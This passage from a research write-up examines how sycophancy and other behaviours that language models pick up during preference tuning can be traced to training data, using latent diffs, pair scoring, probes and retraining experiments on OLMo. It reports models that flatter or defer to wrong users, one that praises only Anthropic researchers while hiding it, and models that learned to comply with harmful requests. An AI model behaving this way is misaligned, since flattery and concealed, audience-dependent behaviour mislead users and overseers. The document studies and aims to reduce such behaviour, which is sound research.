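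The investigator reliably found the models that always flatter their users just by talking to them. It was less successful with models that defer to users who are wrong, identifying the behaviour in 17 of 64 runs by prompting alone and in 41 of 64 runs with summaries of automated test conversations. None of the interpretability tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally.

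Making the model write the user's next message did help. It wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which reflected its training conversations and led the investigator to the behaviour. This worked in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on versions trained less strongly against confessing. The method can recover information about the training data without a diff, though a narrow set of training conversations probably made this easier.

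### Matching the diff to preference pairs

If the preference data are available, researchers can check whether they reward the latents that changed. For each latent *j*, they average its strength over the tokens of the preferred answer and subtract the average for the rejected answer, then average the result over all *N* pairs:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\bar f_j(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \bar f_j(x_i, y_{l,i})\Big]$$

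Here $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_{w,i}$ the preferred answer and $y_{l,i}$ the rejected one. They can run both answers through the model from before preference tuning, so the score reflects the data and not what the model went on to learn. Suppose a diff finds three latents that grew stronger during DPO:

| Latent | Rise in the diff | Mean on preferred | Mean on rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
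| Bulleted lists | 3.0 | 4.00 | 2.50 | +1.50 |
| Apologies | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Validating the user | 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.54 | +0.08 |

The data plainly favour lists, and something else probably strengthened the apologies. The validation latent looks like a weak match overall, but the data could still strongly favour validation for upset users. Suppose that only 200 of the 10,000 prompts come from upset users, and that the latent averages 6 on the preferred answers to those prompts and 2 on the rejected ones. The score on these prompts is +4, but the overall score is only +0.08 because the latent is equally strong in both answers to all the other prompts. To detect such preferences, researchers have to score groups of similar prompts separately, as Bhalla and colleagues did on Dolci's roughly 260,000 pairs.

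They grouped the latents of an SAE into clusters that tend to be active together, then grouped the pairs of answers in two ways: by the subjects the answers covered, regardless of which answer the judge preferred, and by the content of the prompt. In each group of pairs, they measured how much more a latent cluster favoured the preferred answers than it did in the rest of the data. When the pairs were grouped by answer, these scores explained about 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed after DPO, compared with 58% when they were grouped by prompt. The prompt groups were often only around 0.1% of the data, so training on them might not noticeably change the model.

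This is strong evidence that preference data predict what DPO will change, at least on prompts like those in the data. The result is probably due largely to common features such as formatting, which were prominent among the clusters. In another test, described in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the team added goblins to some of the answers, which made the model mention goblins in about half of its responses. The method found the goblins in the data, and changes to the training removed most of their effect.

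The team had expected DPO to increase sycophancy overall, but the instruction-tuned model already scored high on general benchmarks, and DPO changed little. The prompt groups pointed to a narrow exception that few people would think to test for. When messages contained profound-sounding but meaningless ideas about physics, the model praised the user after DPO, while the earlier checkpoint had responded neutrally.

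But matching can also miss the cause. Blank and colleagues traced a rise in sycophancy to the same preference data. The rise came from the contrast between responses written by a large model and a tiny one, not from pairs that showed an assistant giving in. A search for pairs that reward agreement would have found the physics prompts and missed this contrast. The scores might have picked up latents for fluency or length, but nobody looking for sycophancy would have singled them out.

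The amount of data on a subject is also a poor guide. Zhong and Raghunathan classified samples of OLMo's training examples by subject and compared them with the directions they had found in its weight difference. The image generator Midjourney appeared in only about 0.1% of the examples but had three directions, while mathematics appeared in 5% to 8% and had only 15. Shapira and colleagues showed that even a slight preference for agreement can grow into a large effect under strong optimisation.

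*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, presents a method for learning readable descriptions of preference data. According to Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, the method relies on an external embedding model, which turns text into numbers independently of the model in training. It can show what judges preferred without access to any checkpoint. But the model in training may represent the answers differently, so it could learn something different from them.

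Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, start from a known reward and ask how accurately a model has learned it. They use the term learned feedback pattern for the changes in activations that help a model do better under its training objective. In one task, they rewarded small models for positive words, using a list with human ratings from −4 to +4. They then compared the model's activations on triples such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used these comparisons to train a probe that estimates the reward implied by the activations, and checked its estimates against the human ratings.

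A gap between the two would suggest that the model had learned something other than what the developer rewarded. A similar test for sycophancy could check whether agreeing replies rate higher in the model's activations than in a reward model's scores. But this test requires already knowing the training signal, so it can't identify an unknown one.

Researchers can also start from persona vectors, using them to screen training data for examples that would push a model towards a trait. Sun, Conmy and Engels did something similar for values. They compared activation differences on the DPO pairs with directions for each value, which predicted how OLMo 3's values would change during DPO without any training, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

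Xiao and Aranguri extended the idea to behaviours that nobody had chosen in advance. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with certain harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, although the instruction-tuned version had refused them. For 150 such requests, they ran both versions' replies through the instruction-tuned model. They subtracted the average activation on the refusal from the average activation on the harmful reply to get a direction for the behaviour. For each training pair, they likewise subtracted the average activation on the rejected answer from that on the preferred one, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the direction.

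In the toy space with two numbers per activation, suppose the behaviour's direction is (3, 4). A pair with a difference of (6, 8) has a similarity of 1, a pair with (5, 0) has 0.6, and a pair with (4, −3) has 0. The top pairs in the real data were mostly offensive requests where the preferred answer complied and the rejected answer refused. To find a direction for undue validation, researchers could use cases where replies to upset users became more validating after DPO. They would need to compare replies of similar length and warmth, or the direction would also reflect differences in those qualities.

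In this method, only the instruction-tuned model processes the texts, so the direction captures how the two models' replies differ, rather than a difference between their activations. The later checkpoint contributes only its replies. Scoring a changed latent on the pairs, as in the table above, would instead link it to the data.

Gradient-based methods estimate how each training example affected a particular output without comparing their content. Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Influence* that when these methods start from a single output, they can favour training examples with similar wording over those with similar meaning. They instead trace a concept back to the training data. This would suit undue validation, which can be worded in many ways.

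### Retraining without the suspected pairs

A match between a latent and some of the preference pairs only suggests that those pairs produced the latent. The pairs might reward validation while the model learned it from something else, or the preferred answers might be longer as well as more validating. This can be tested by removing the pairs, retraining from the same starting checkpoint, and checking whether the latent and the behaviour change. Another run with the same number of random pairs removed shows how much of the effect comes from having less data.

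Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 top-ranked of OLMo 2's 378,000 preference pairs, which cut the rate of harmful replies by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the top pairs instead cut it by 78% but slightly worsened maths performance. Twenty models had written the answers, and removing the data from the four worst cut the rate by 84%. So pairs with the wrong kind of preferred answer seem to cause much of the problem.

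The most relevant test for undue validation gave a different result. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied behaviors that OLMo 3 7B acquires during instruction tuning, including telling users their feelings are valid. They trained a small adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the original data. They ranked the examples with several methods, including a language-model judge, probes, activation differences and gradients, and retrained without the top 10% or 25%.

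Removing these examples had no more effect on the validation habit than removing random ones. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", so a 10% cut should have been large enough to remove the obvious ones. The ranking methods can work. When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, the model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that the judge ranked highest reduced this to zero, and removing the probe's top 6,000 reduced it to 2.7%. Among the ordinary habits, only refusing harmful requests responded clearly to filtering.

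The validation habit may be part of a general assistant manner that almost any chat data can bring out. Rosser and Lee found that training only on coding problems also produced it, though less strongly. But when they cut off the tuned model's replies just before the habit appeared and let both models continue, the results suggested that instruction tuning had taught the habit and not merely brought it out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier checkpoint, before the developers had added instruction data to pretraining.

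Their set-up has limits, since the adapter saw little data and often failed to act as an assistant at all. It also used example answers, so it doesn't show that preference pairs are equally hard to filter. But Bhalla and colleagues had a similar problem with preference data. Their best intervention lowered the physics sycophancy on average, though the reduction was not statistically reliable. They suggest that this behaviour overlaps too much with other things the model learns.

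If the behaviour remains after retraining without the suspected data, the match may have been wrong, or other data may produce the same behaviour. Suppose a developer uses both a ratings reward and warm examples, and the validation latent rises from 2 to 6 with either alone and to 6.5 with both. Removing just one lowers it by only 0.5, so each looks unimportant. Only a run without either would show how much they contribute together.

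The GPT-4o arithmetic has the opposite problem, because undoing any one of the three changes would have put the candid reply ahead. Either way, the developer has to test combinations of changes. For the three groups of changes that OpenAI named, this means eight training runs, one for each combination from none to all three, preferably repeated with different random seeds. Only OpenAI could do this for GPT-4o, but anyone with enough computing power can run the equivalent on OLMo, whose data, recipes and checkpoints are public.
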